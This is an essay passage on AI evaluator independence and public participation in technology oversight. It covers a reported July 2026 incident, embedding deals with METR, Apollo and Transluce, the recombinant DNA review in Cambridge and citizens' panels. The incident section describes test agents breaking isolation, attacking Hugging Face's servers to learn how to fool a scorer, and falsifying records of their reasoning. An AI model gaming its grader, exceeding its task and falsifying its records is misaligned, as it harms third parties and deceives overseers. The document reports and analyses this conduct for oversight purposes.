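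The proposed institute would find influence and money harder to get. A company may ignore a bad result from a small market, but a regional body could warn dozens of governments at once before they bought the product. The proposal also doesn't address the risk of a conflict of interest. Governments run several of the systems on Orembo's list, including automated welfare and digital identity schemes that citizens can't meaningfully refuse. An institute that answers to the African Union would answer to those same governments, much as the Californian evaluators depend on the companies they assess.

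## Outside evaluators after the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

Evaluators in rich countries also depend on the organisations they check. The clearest evidence comes from the aftermath of a July 2026 attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. AI companies then promised evaluators far deeper access, and by early October evaluators were bargaining with OpenAI over how much of that access they would get.

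### What six days inside OpenAI revealed

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI.

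Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer into passing them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had got each answer, so they researched ways to falsify those records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

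A lay inquiry could not have found this motive. Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack to law enforcement, but explaining it required studying about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, working out which passages were false, and noticing which data OpenAI had not yet supplied. Even the specialists who did this at first mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project, and they learned of the mistake only on their third visit. The motive matters in practice because a company that thought its agents were after the answers might only have restricted access to them.

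Still, three people could not read everything in six days, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators' own report makes much the same admission.)

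OpenAI also limited the investigation to certain dates and excluded earlier incidents during training, its own internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain the agents' choices much better than OpenAI's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that wants OpenAI's non-profit parent to answer for the attack, notes that OpenAI's staff decided how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume work after a partial fix. A legislator or a judge could ask about these decisions without understanding the transcripts. California's attorney general has started to, alleging in his lawsuit that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

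METR wants later investigations to go further, with outsiders establishing whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address its cause, The Decoder reported. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Promises of employee-level access

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing access inside the company, and to give them the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

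The case for embedding is that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release, while much of the danger depends on how developers use and supervise models internally. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The July attack fits this argument because it came out of a test OpenAI was running itself. Short tests can also mislead because models may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

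Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

On September 18, a network of evaluation groups published five conditions for embedding in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

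- Evaluators must be independent. They may not do other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions that protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security.
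- Companies must not retaliate, and evaluators need funding that will survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Accenture's other work for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the first condition. Four days after the letter, OpenAI published its own list of four areas to assess and seven principles for assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a dangerous flaw, but the company being assessed was writing rules for its assessors.

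### The White House accord and the standards authority

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

It also offers the companies federal approval to meet regularly and set safety standards. The companies had complained that antitrust law discouraged them from coordinating on safety. But the next morning the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, disclosed an investigation into several of the signatories, and days later Trump put him on the task force that deals with the companies. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that the administration can now approve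 the self-regulation it likes and threaten any coordinated slowdown it dislikes.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to a report in The Information cited by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

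The model is FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. Austin objects that FINRA works because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. The three companies had wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

The body's power to certify auditors could help evaluators if it stopped individual companies from turning away certified critics. It could also hurt evaluators if the companies controlled the body, because the companies would then decide who counts as a qualified expert as well as who gets access. The reports do not establish who would govern the body.

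### The October dismissals

By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and did not put the reason in writing. He also wrote that talking to METR had been his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

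OpenAI's research leaders replied in a note that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' public letter had covered, and that OpenAI had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives the note in full. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI was no more specific.

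An outsider can't settle this, because a company can have good reasons to keep a disciplinary case private and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. But the dismissals could harm evaluators whoever is right. An employee who believes a colleague lost his job over his contact with METR will probably say less to the next evaluator. California's new whistleblower rules might not reassure her, because they do not cover reports to outside evaluators.

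### OpenAI's November programme

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which training rewards desired behaviour | One training run, though a second, broader assessment is under discussion |
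| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

The most restrictive term is pre-approval. If an employee whom OpenAI has not cleared contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Assessors need those messages to know what staff worry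 about when no outsider is asking.

The programme is still an improvement on testing a finished model from outside. Assessors will see unreleased models, training data and versions of models saved partway through training. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to publish which access requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to the board committee that oversees safety.

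OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A cautious start is easy to defend, because OpenAI's own agents had just escaped a test environment and each additional person with full access increases the risk of leaks.

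This is a good defence of a pilot, but it does not show that OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but applied the same test and concluded that the access was nothing like employee level. He also pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is a serious gap because the company's Preparedness Framework leaves so much discretion to the people who apply it.

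### How evaluators depend on companies

The outside evaluators depend on OpenAI more for computing than for salaries. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. Transluce is not accepting payment either, and OpenAI will cover its computing costs.

Access puts more pressure on outside evaluators than money does. METR told NPR's readers that free use of products and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies", which was no secret. In an unusually frank footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions while they were drafting and negotiating redactions. An honest evaluator would feel this pressure as much as a dishonest one. Wijk and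 colleagues stand by their conclusions.

Companies also control what evaluators publish and how long they have to test. OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators publish thirty of the more than one hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning quoted in their private report. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it. SecureBio agreed to test the original GPT-6 Astra in five working days and got four, although the AI Evaluator Forum says in a standard that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

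Staff overlap as well. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that develops methods for auditing AI companies, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Markus Anderljung, who helped draft the European code, also co-wrote GovAI's paper and signed the evaluators' letter. These connections mean that a small group keeps defining good oversight, though they don't make people loyal to their former employers, as Kokotajlo's remark shows.

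Commercial ties are a more direct worry with Goodfire. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire declined. Goodfire could still have reason to please OpenAI as a possible buyer or customer.

Transluce best illustrates how little bargaining power outside evaluators have. According to its *Governance* page, it founded and chairs the forum that published the minimum conditions. Its chief executive also signed the letter. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms well short of those conditions. It was open about this and may have judged that poor access was better than none. But if the organisation leading the effort to set standards can't get OpenAI to meet them, a smaller evaluator has little hope of doing so.

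Some of these problems have technical remedies. In one pilot at Google DeepMind, the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not prepare for them. Laws can also change the bargaining between developers and evaluators. Illinois, for example, will require independent audits of large developers from 2028.

### Four open letters

Evaluators were one of several groups asking for more oversight. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares their letter with three others. Pielemeier is not a neutral judge of the human rights letter, because he directs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind it.

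| Letter | Organisers | Signatories | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | AI company employees, with two non-profits | 1,386 employees | The US government should help to buy time to address risks and strengthen oversight |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, September | AI Evaluator Forum | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives | Independence and deep access for evaluators |
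| *Trust Needs Evidence*, October | Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials | Independent evaluation with internationally comparable standards |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, October | A project co-led from Delhi | 84, mainly academics, civil society groups and technical experts from the global majority | Inclusive, rights-centred oversight |

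"Global majority" here means people from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions that hold most of the world's population.

All four letters treat independent oversight as essential and respond to how fast AI is advancing, but they differ over what that speed puts at risk. The employees worry that competition between companies and countries leaves too little time for safety work. The human rights letter makes a similar point and adds that competition worsens existing inequality and widens gaps in regulators' capacity. It also says that assessments work better when companies, civil society, academics and technical experts develop the framework together.

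Few people signed more than one letter, and the organisers worked at about the same time without coordinating. Pielemeier takes this as a sign that the field lacks coherence. One would also expect this from Roytburg and Miller's network of co-authors, since people mostly sign what their colleagues send them. The signature counts mean little, because a petition inside a few large companies can gather signatures much faster than one spread across dozens of countries, and a count doesn't show how many people would have signed if asked.

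The signatories of the evaluators' letter are more mixed than the critics' argument suggests. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophic risk, signed it. So did Seth Lazar, who had called the prevailing safety agenda inadequate, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. People on both sides of the dispute about expertise evidently agreed that companies were sharing too little.

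### Company control as a rival explanation

This agreement suggests that technical expertise isn't enough to get a say. The critics claim that scarce technical skill keeps affected publics out. But METR's researchers have that skill, and OpenAI still decided how long they could stay, which questions they could answer and what they could quote. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, is an AI company with capable engineers, yet OpenAI set the terms of the investigation with METR and Redwood. Korbak was an expert inside OpenAI, and he too had less say than his expertise would suggest.

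Control over access explains these cases better than expertise does. Whoever owns the models and records decides who sees them, and a virologist without permission learns no more than a warehouse worker. Control also explains why evaluators rarely influence the limit on acceptable harm. Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice, and no embedded evaluator has been asked to review it.

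Calling this control "corporate" leaves out the government's role. Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against the companies if they tried to slow down. The executives who decide how much the evaluators see are under pressure from officials, and neither group needs the public's agreement, even though polls find that most Americans want federal rules.

The critics can reasonably answer that if OpenAI granted everything in the evaluators' letter, evaluators could read its internal messages, question any engineer and publish what they found, but a call-centre worker whose employer replaced her with a chatbot would have no more say than before. The letter asks companies to include "differing viewpoints", but only from evaluation organisations with deep technical expertise, and it gives affected people no right to suggest what the evaluators should investigate.

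Expertise also helps companies keep control. OpenAI can name four respected research groups as outside checks on its work, all of which will study how models behave. It chose the kind of expert as well as the individual experts. The July investigation had the same bias, since specialists in AI behaviour were asked about the agents' behaviour but not about the decisions of the people in charge. A panel that included a union safety officer or an accident investigator might have asked about those decisions first.

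Expertise largely determines who gets invited, and control determines what they may see and say. Control probably matters more for the decisions, because even the invited specialists could not change them. But the critics are right that removing that control would not be enough.

The evaluators' defenders can reply that disclosure has to come first, because people can't contest a decision they know nothing about. Without METR's report, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what 1,200 agents did. The letter also describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider oversight. This defense is persuasive as long as evaluators can publish, but the redaction rules and the ban on discussing internal-only models restrict what they can publish.

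Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such a law would give evaluators the bargaining power they lack. To give affected people standing too, it would need something like a right for them to ask evaluators to investigate a particular harm and to receive a reasoned answer.

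## Citizens judging hazardous technology, from recombinant DNA to AI

A right to ask for an investigation is of little use to people who can't judge its findings, and many specialists think lay people can't judge findings about catastrophic risk. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave this belief a rough test in 1976, when it asked a group of residents whether experiments planned at Harvard and MIT could endanger the public.

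The experiments used recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that laboratory bacteria carrying new genes might escape and cause a new disease, and in 1974 leading researchers in the field called for a pause on the riskiest work.

### The scientists' meeting at Asilomar

In February 1975 the researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA research. Dworkin (1978), a law professor, gives an eyewitness account in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*. Six scientists organised the meeting and 134 more attended, along with sixteen journalists and four lawyers, including Dworkin. The most vocal scientific opponents of the research stayed away and sent an open letter accusing molecular biologists of usurping a decision in which the public should have taken part.

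The programme left very little time for policy. For three days the scientists showed one another data, and the chairs ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order, although speakers repeatedly said that scientists had to avoid outside control. On the last evening three of the lawyers spoke for 20 minutes each. Dworkin drew the strongest reaction of the night when he said that researchers might be liable if their work injured anyone. At 8:30 the next morning the organisers handed out a 2,500-word statement, and the meeting had to end by noon. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg complained that the group was being "railroaded", but a large majority adopted the statement. It lifted the pause, subject to safeguards, and became the basis for guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued in June 1976.

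Dworkin objected that experts in one subject had made social policy without much discussion of it, though he did not think the organisers had behaved badly. They had stopped their own work, warned the public, and invited both the press and their opponents. WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* reports that Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers, later recalled that people at the meeting were mostly excited about the work, even though the meeting had been called because of its dangers. Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that this kind of self-government protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but led to distrust later.

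### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Harvard's plan for a new P3 laboratory became widely known in June 1976. The NIH guidelines sorted laboratories into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. The city council held two crowded hearings. At the second, it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and agreed to set up a review board, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

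The hearings looked like an unpromising start for public judgment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that something like a Frankenstein could crawl out of the laboratory. Councillors asked scientists whether the risk was zero, and the scientists answered with probabilities, which reassured few people, according to a Cambridge Day retrospective (2026).

The city manager, James Sullivan, then had to choose the board. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. He expected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens to spend its time fighting over the neutral members. He rejected a board of biologists because scientists' disagreement about the hazards had brought the matter to the city in the first place, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

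He named nine residents instead:

- the city's health commissioner
- a doctor certified in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a structural engineer
- the associate director of a social and environmental policy programme at Tufts University
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- two former city councillors, one of whom had also been mayor

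According to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), the health commissioner gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left four men and four women. None of them had done biological research, but the panel was not entirely lay because it included an infectious-disease doctor.

The board's question was whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire scientific consultants, and it could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory designs and for reports from their safety committees. Over more than four months it heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, famous advocates of the research, laboratory technicians, and members of Science for the People, a radical scientists' group. (Park and Thacher were writing in that group's magazine, so they had a side in the dispute.)

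In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. Every P3 experiment had to use at least an "EK-2" organism, a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The board also wanted stronger university safety committees, monitoring for escaped organisms, local health studies, and a city committee to oversee the work. It asked the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers.

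Scientists on both sides approved. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement", Dalton reported in the *Harvard Crimson* article *DNA, Eventually*. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had one reservation, that the EK-2 rule would have been strict enough for P4 work. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who chaired the board, answered that federal officials might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra precaution put little burden on researchers.

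The council adopted the recommendations in February 1977. Vellucci joined the unanimous vote after his proposal for a complete ban failed, Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The city's rules also required universities to put laboratory technicians on their safety committees and to train staff in safety, according to the National Library of Medicine.

| | Asilomar, 1975 | Cambridge board, 1976–77 |
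|---|---|---|
| Who decided | 140 scientists, with four lawyers present | Eight voting residents |
| Who chose them | Six of the scientists | The city manager |
| Time spent | Three and a half days | More than four months |
| Policy discussion | Mostly one evening | The whole of the board's work |
| Result | Basis for federal guidelines | City law that added to those guidelines |

### How far the Cambridge case goes

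The board is good evidence that lay people can judge a catastrophic risk. Its members began with no training in the subject, and they accepted that the risk would never be zero even though the city was frightened. They also noticed a risk that the guidelines had played down. Sheldon Krimsky, the member from Tufts, wrote that the NIH concentrated on organisms that might spread quickly, while the board worried about harm that could take years to appear. The board wanted a register of workers for this reason, since nobody can trace a disease that develops slowly to a laboratory without knowing who worked there.

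The evidence is weaker on whether lay people would detect a danger that experts had missed. Nobody has since linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research, so the board never faced the harder test of judging a technology that was about to cause a disaster. The board also did not have to invent the rules, because scientists had written the guidelines and the EK-2 idea came from a University of Michigan study. The residents chose among safeguards that specialists had designed and decided how cautious to be. This fits Christiano's division of labour, in which citizens choose aims and experts supply means, quite well.

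The eight residents could choose well partly because the experts disagreed in public. Park and Thacher thought the board's critical attitude depended on hearing opposing scientists and technicians as witnesses. They also compared its members with government ministers, who cannot follow the technical details either and have to judge which advisers are credible and what those advisers stand to gain. If the scientists had agreed, or if one side had kept its data secret, the residents would have had much less evidence for judging their claims.

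Secrecy is the most serious difference between the Cambridge case and AI. The Cambridge board worried about accidents, so Harvard could show it the laboratory plans without making one more likely. Evaluators who test whether a model can help with weapons have to assume attackers will read their reports.

A second difference is jurisdiction. Councillor Barbara Ackerman, who steered the proposals through, doubted that the city could stop the research altogether, because scientists would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. But the city could inspect laboratories within its limits. A city cannot inspect a model that runs in distant data centres, and California has barred its cities from making new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

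Despite these limits, people have recommended the board as a model for AI. Michael John Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, wrote in the *Observer* that Cambridge had found a path that "runs through the public rather than around it", according to MIT News. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* (2026), the historian Luis Campos makes the more modest claim that people weigh the promise and danger of new technologies in familiar ways even when the technologies differ.

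### What sheep farmers and AIDS patients knew

The Cambridge residents contributed judgment. In two other well-known cases, people without scientific credentials contributed facts.

Rain in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there for what it expected to be about three weeks. Its scientists were relying on experience with clay soils, which trap caesium, but the acid, peaty soil of the uplands left it available to the grass, and the sheep kept eating it. The last restrictions on Cumbrian farms ended in 2012.

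The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, and his *May the Sheep Safely Graze?* (1996) describes what the scientists had failed to ask them. Officials suggested keeping the sheep in the valleys, where there was less contamination. The farmers knew that valley grass was scarce and that grazing it early would leave them short of feed later. An adviser suggested feeding them straw, which hill sheep hardly eat. Scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce the caesium the animals absorbed. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition in a pen and spoil the results. The scientists eventually abandoned the experiment.

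The farmers knew how these sheep behaved on these hills, which determined whether the advice would work, though they knew no more about the soil chemistry than the scientists did.

*Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes AIDS activists who went further and taught themselves enough virology and trial design to argue with researchers. In the late 1980s, American researchers wanted "clean" trials, in which patients took only the trial drug or a placebo. The activists knew that some desperate patients had chemists test their pills to find out whether they were on the placebo, pooled their pills with other participants', or took other medicines without telling the doctors. A trial that looked rigorous on paper could therefore produce misleading data. Activists argued for broader entry rules and for letting patients take drugs that prevented other infections. Several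 statisticians came to agree, and activists won seats on the committees that planned government trials.

Epstein's account describes a mixed record. Activists had pressed regulators to approve drugs faster on preliminary evidence, but by the mid-1990s some were asking for larger trials before approval, because patients did not know whether the approved drugs kept them alive longer. The leading activists were also mostly white, educated men, and as they learned more science, they grew more distant from the other patients they spoke for.

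Collins and Evans used both cases to argue against many of their colleagues, who had concluded that because scientists can learn from farmers, the public should take part in technical decisions generally. They replied that the farmers were experts without certificates. The case does not suggest that a shopper who buys lamb in London knows how sheep graze. They called the difficulty of deciding where participation should stop the "problem of extension", and warned that a society with no answer to it would end up treating every opinion on a technical question as equally good.

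The warning also applies to AI. A nurse who sees a translation app fail, or a data labeller who sees what a developer rewards, has the same kind of claim as the farmers, because they know something the evaluators don't. Someone whose only connection to a model is that it might one day help an attacker can claim a say only in how much risk to accept, as the Cambridge residents did.

### Public red-teaming

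Public red-teaming is meant to collect the kind of knowledge that the nurse and the data labeller have. Organisers give members of the public access to a model and a set of harms to look for, such as invented facts or insults to a particular group. Participants write prompts that might produce those harms and submit each prompt with the model's answer. Judges or other participants decide whether the answer counts as a failure. Developers can use the collected prompts and answers to measure how often a model breaks its rules or to train it not to.

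The best-known event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large computer security conference in the United States, after the White House announced that leading developers would take part. Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge that began a month earlier, crowdsourced examples of failures in programs that turn text into images. In February 2024, organisers in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran an event that focused less on attacking the models than on discussing how people might use them in Black life.

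Researchers who attended the DEF CON event and interviewed 28 red-teaming practitioners found that people expected two things from such events. Some wanted feedback that improves the product, such as a list of prompts that make a model misbehave. Others wanted public discussion of what the technology is for and whether its makers use their power properly. The researchers thought each had its place. Companies mostly ask for product feedback. Even in their more ambitious experiments, such as Anthropic's use of crowdsourced views to write rules for a model, they turn what people say into instructions for a system they still control.

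Participants also had doubts. A community college student thought the events could make AI more equitable but worried that companies were really there to harvest data. A Tulsa attendee compared presenting the material to giving "caviar to a baby", because most people there were beginners. An industry practitioner pointed out that users don't know whether pressing a chatbot's thumbs-down button changes the model's training. Independent testers in the United States also risk account suspension or a lawsuit if they probe a model without permission.

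The interviews show what organisers and participants hoped for, but they are weaker evidence about whether any model became safer. They also suggest that lay testers are most useful for finding problems they can recognise themselves, as a fluent speaker can immediately recognise an insult or a bad translation. A lay tester who got a model to describe how to alter a virus could not tell whether the description was correct, and expert testers of Claude Opus 5.5 found that non-specialists missed this kind of error.

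### A local dialogue and three poll results

Organisers could use a citizens' panel to ask people how much risk they will accept, which red-teaming does not do. On such a panel, a small group of residents hears evidence, questions witnesses and gives reasons for its conclusions.

Residents from across Cambridgeshire, England, deliberated between November 2025 and May 2026 on how local government should use AI, according to ai@cam's *AI in Local Government, principles and practice* (2026). They talked to researchers and local authorities, and the dialogue helped shape projects, according to the report's foreword. The subject suits residents well because they use the services, they can see when a service fails, and nobody has to keep the evidence secret. Deciding how much pandemic risk a company may impose is much harder, so the exercise is better evidence that people will give up their time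 to deliberate about AI than of how they would handle a catastrophic risk.

Polls reach far more people. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of respondents said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

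These large majorities make it hard for an official to claim that the public is indifferent. But respondents answer alone, in a minute or so, without hearing witnesses or having to defend their answers to someone who disagrees. The wording is also broad enough that someone who dislikes a nearby data centre might support the pause without worrying about AI. The question about standards mentions a slowdown but not how large it would be, and some of the 86% might change their minds if it delayed a treatment they needed.

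Deliberation can change people's views a great deal. According to Park and Thacher, two Cambridge councillors said that many residents were suspicious of Harvard's plans and some wanted a ban. But eight residents who heard 75 hours of evidence recommended against a ban. Nobody polled the city in 1976, so the size of the shift is unknown, and Sullivan had picked residents he expected to be open-minded. Still, if the council had followed the mood at its hearings, it would probably have made a worse decision than it did seven months later.

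### Priorities, thresholds and vetoes

Proposals to give affected groups more than a chance to be heard differ in how much power they would grant. The mildest would let people influence what evaluators test. A nurses' association, for example, could ask for a test of medical translation without knowing how to write one. Specialists would still control the method, so Collins and Evans would have little reason to object.

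There is also a technical reason to want such requests. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that test designers average away disagreement among the people who rate a model's answers, or drop the disputed examples from their data. A model can then score well while regularly failing a minority whose standards differ from the majority's, and people in that minority are well placed to notice. A right to nominate tests could still go to whoever is best organised, and companies might collect requests instead of acting on them, so companies would also need a duty to reply with reasons.

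Giving a panel authority over capability thresholds is a bigger step. A panel would be poor at deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it could set the relative weight of a missed danger and a needless restriction. The usual objection, that panels are too slow, is a good one if a panel has to review every release. Cambridge took seven months from the moratorium to the ordinance, while Anthropic released version 5.2 of its leading model about ten weeks after version 5.1. Speed matters much less if the panel sets the weights in advance and revisits them every year or two. The work required is also modest, since eight people hearing 75 hours of evidence would spend 600 hours listening, plus preparation and staff work.

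The strongest proposals include a veto. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving the public more power over riskier uses of AI. Low-risk uses would get public comment periods and hearings, and medium-risk uses would go to citizens' panels. For high-risk uses, affected communities and other groups would share formal authority, including vetoes and a right of appeal. The system would be phased in over six years, starting with city trials on uses such as political chatbots.

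A veto makes most sense where a system is used in a specific place and affects a specific group of people, such as a hospital's triage software or a council's benefits system. A general-purpose model affects nearly everyone, and someone has to decide which organisations speak for them. Suppose that ten groups each hold a veto and each independently blocks one release in ten. All ten would then approve only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of releases. Real groups would often agree with one another, so the true figure would be higher, but adding groups cannot raise it. A veto can stop a model that a community fears, but it cannot make a developer test for a harm that nobody at the company has considered.

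Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that they have no clear method for identifying legitimate community representatives, that deliberation could exceed an organisation's resources, that participants might manipulate the process, and that powerful companies might refuse to comply. The problems of resources and manipulation look manageable. Identifying representatives is a more serious problem for a veto than for a panel, because an unrepresentative group with a veto can impose its decision rather than just give bad advice.

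Cambridge has something like a veto over recombinant DNA research. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), the current ordinance, bans work at the highest containment level within the city. Elected councillors passed that rule, so it is clear whom they represent. Below that level, laboratories need an annual permit. Each institution's safety committee must include someone from the surrounding community, approved by the city's health policy board, and the health commissioner can close a laboratory at once if a violation threatens the public. About 130 biotechnology companies hold permits. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's committee, told Cambridge Day that the rules were part of what attracted the first of them, though as an official in charge of the scheme he is not a neutral judge.

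The ordinance also guards against capture better than most AI oversight does. The city charges the costs of the committee's staff and consultants to the permit holders, who pay for their inspectors but don't choose them. An evaluator that gets both its computing credits and its access from OpenAI is much more exposed to capture. The choice of members is harder to protect. Sullivan kept out people with a professional interest in the research, but Park and Thacher warned that other cities could not count on the official in charge to choose members as well.

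A company or government can also consult the public for appearance's sake, after it has already made its decision. About a thousand people took part in drafting the European code of practice, for example, but companies still set their own limits on acceptable risk. Cambridge was protected against this because the council had stopped the research until the board reported. The board's advice was not binding, but the halt gave the universities a reason to answer its questions. The delay affected MIT, which had some P3 laboratories ready for use, while Harvard's would not open until May or June. A panel advising a company with a fixed release date has no such leverage, however well its members are chosen.
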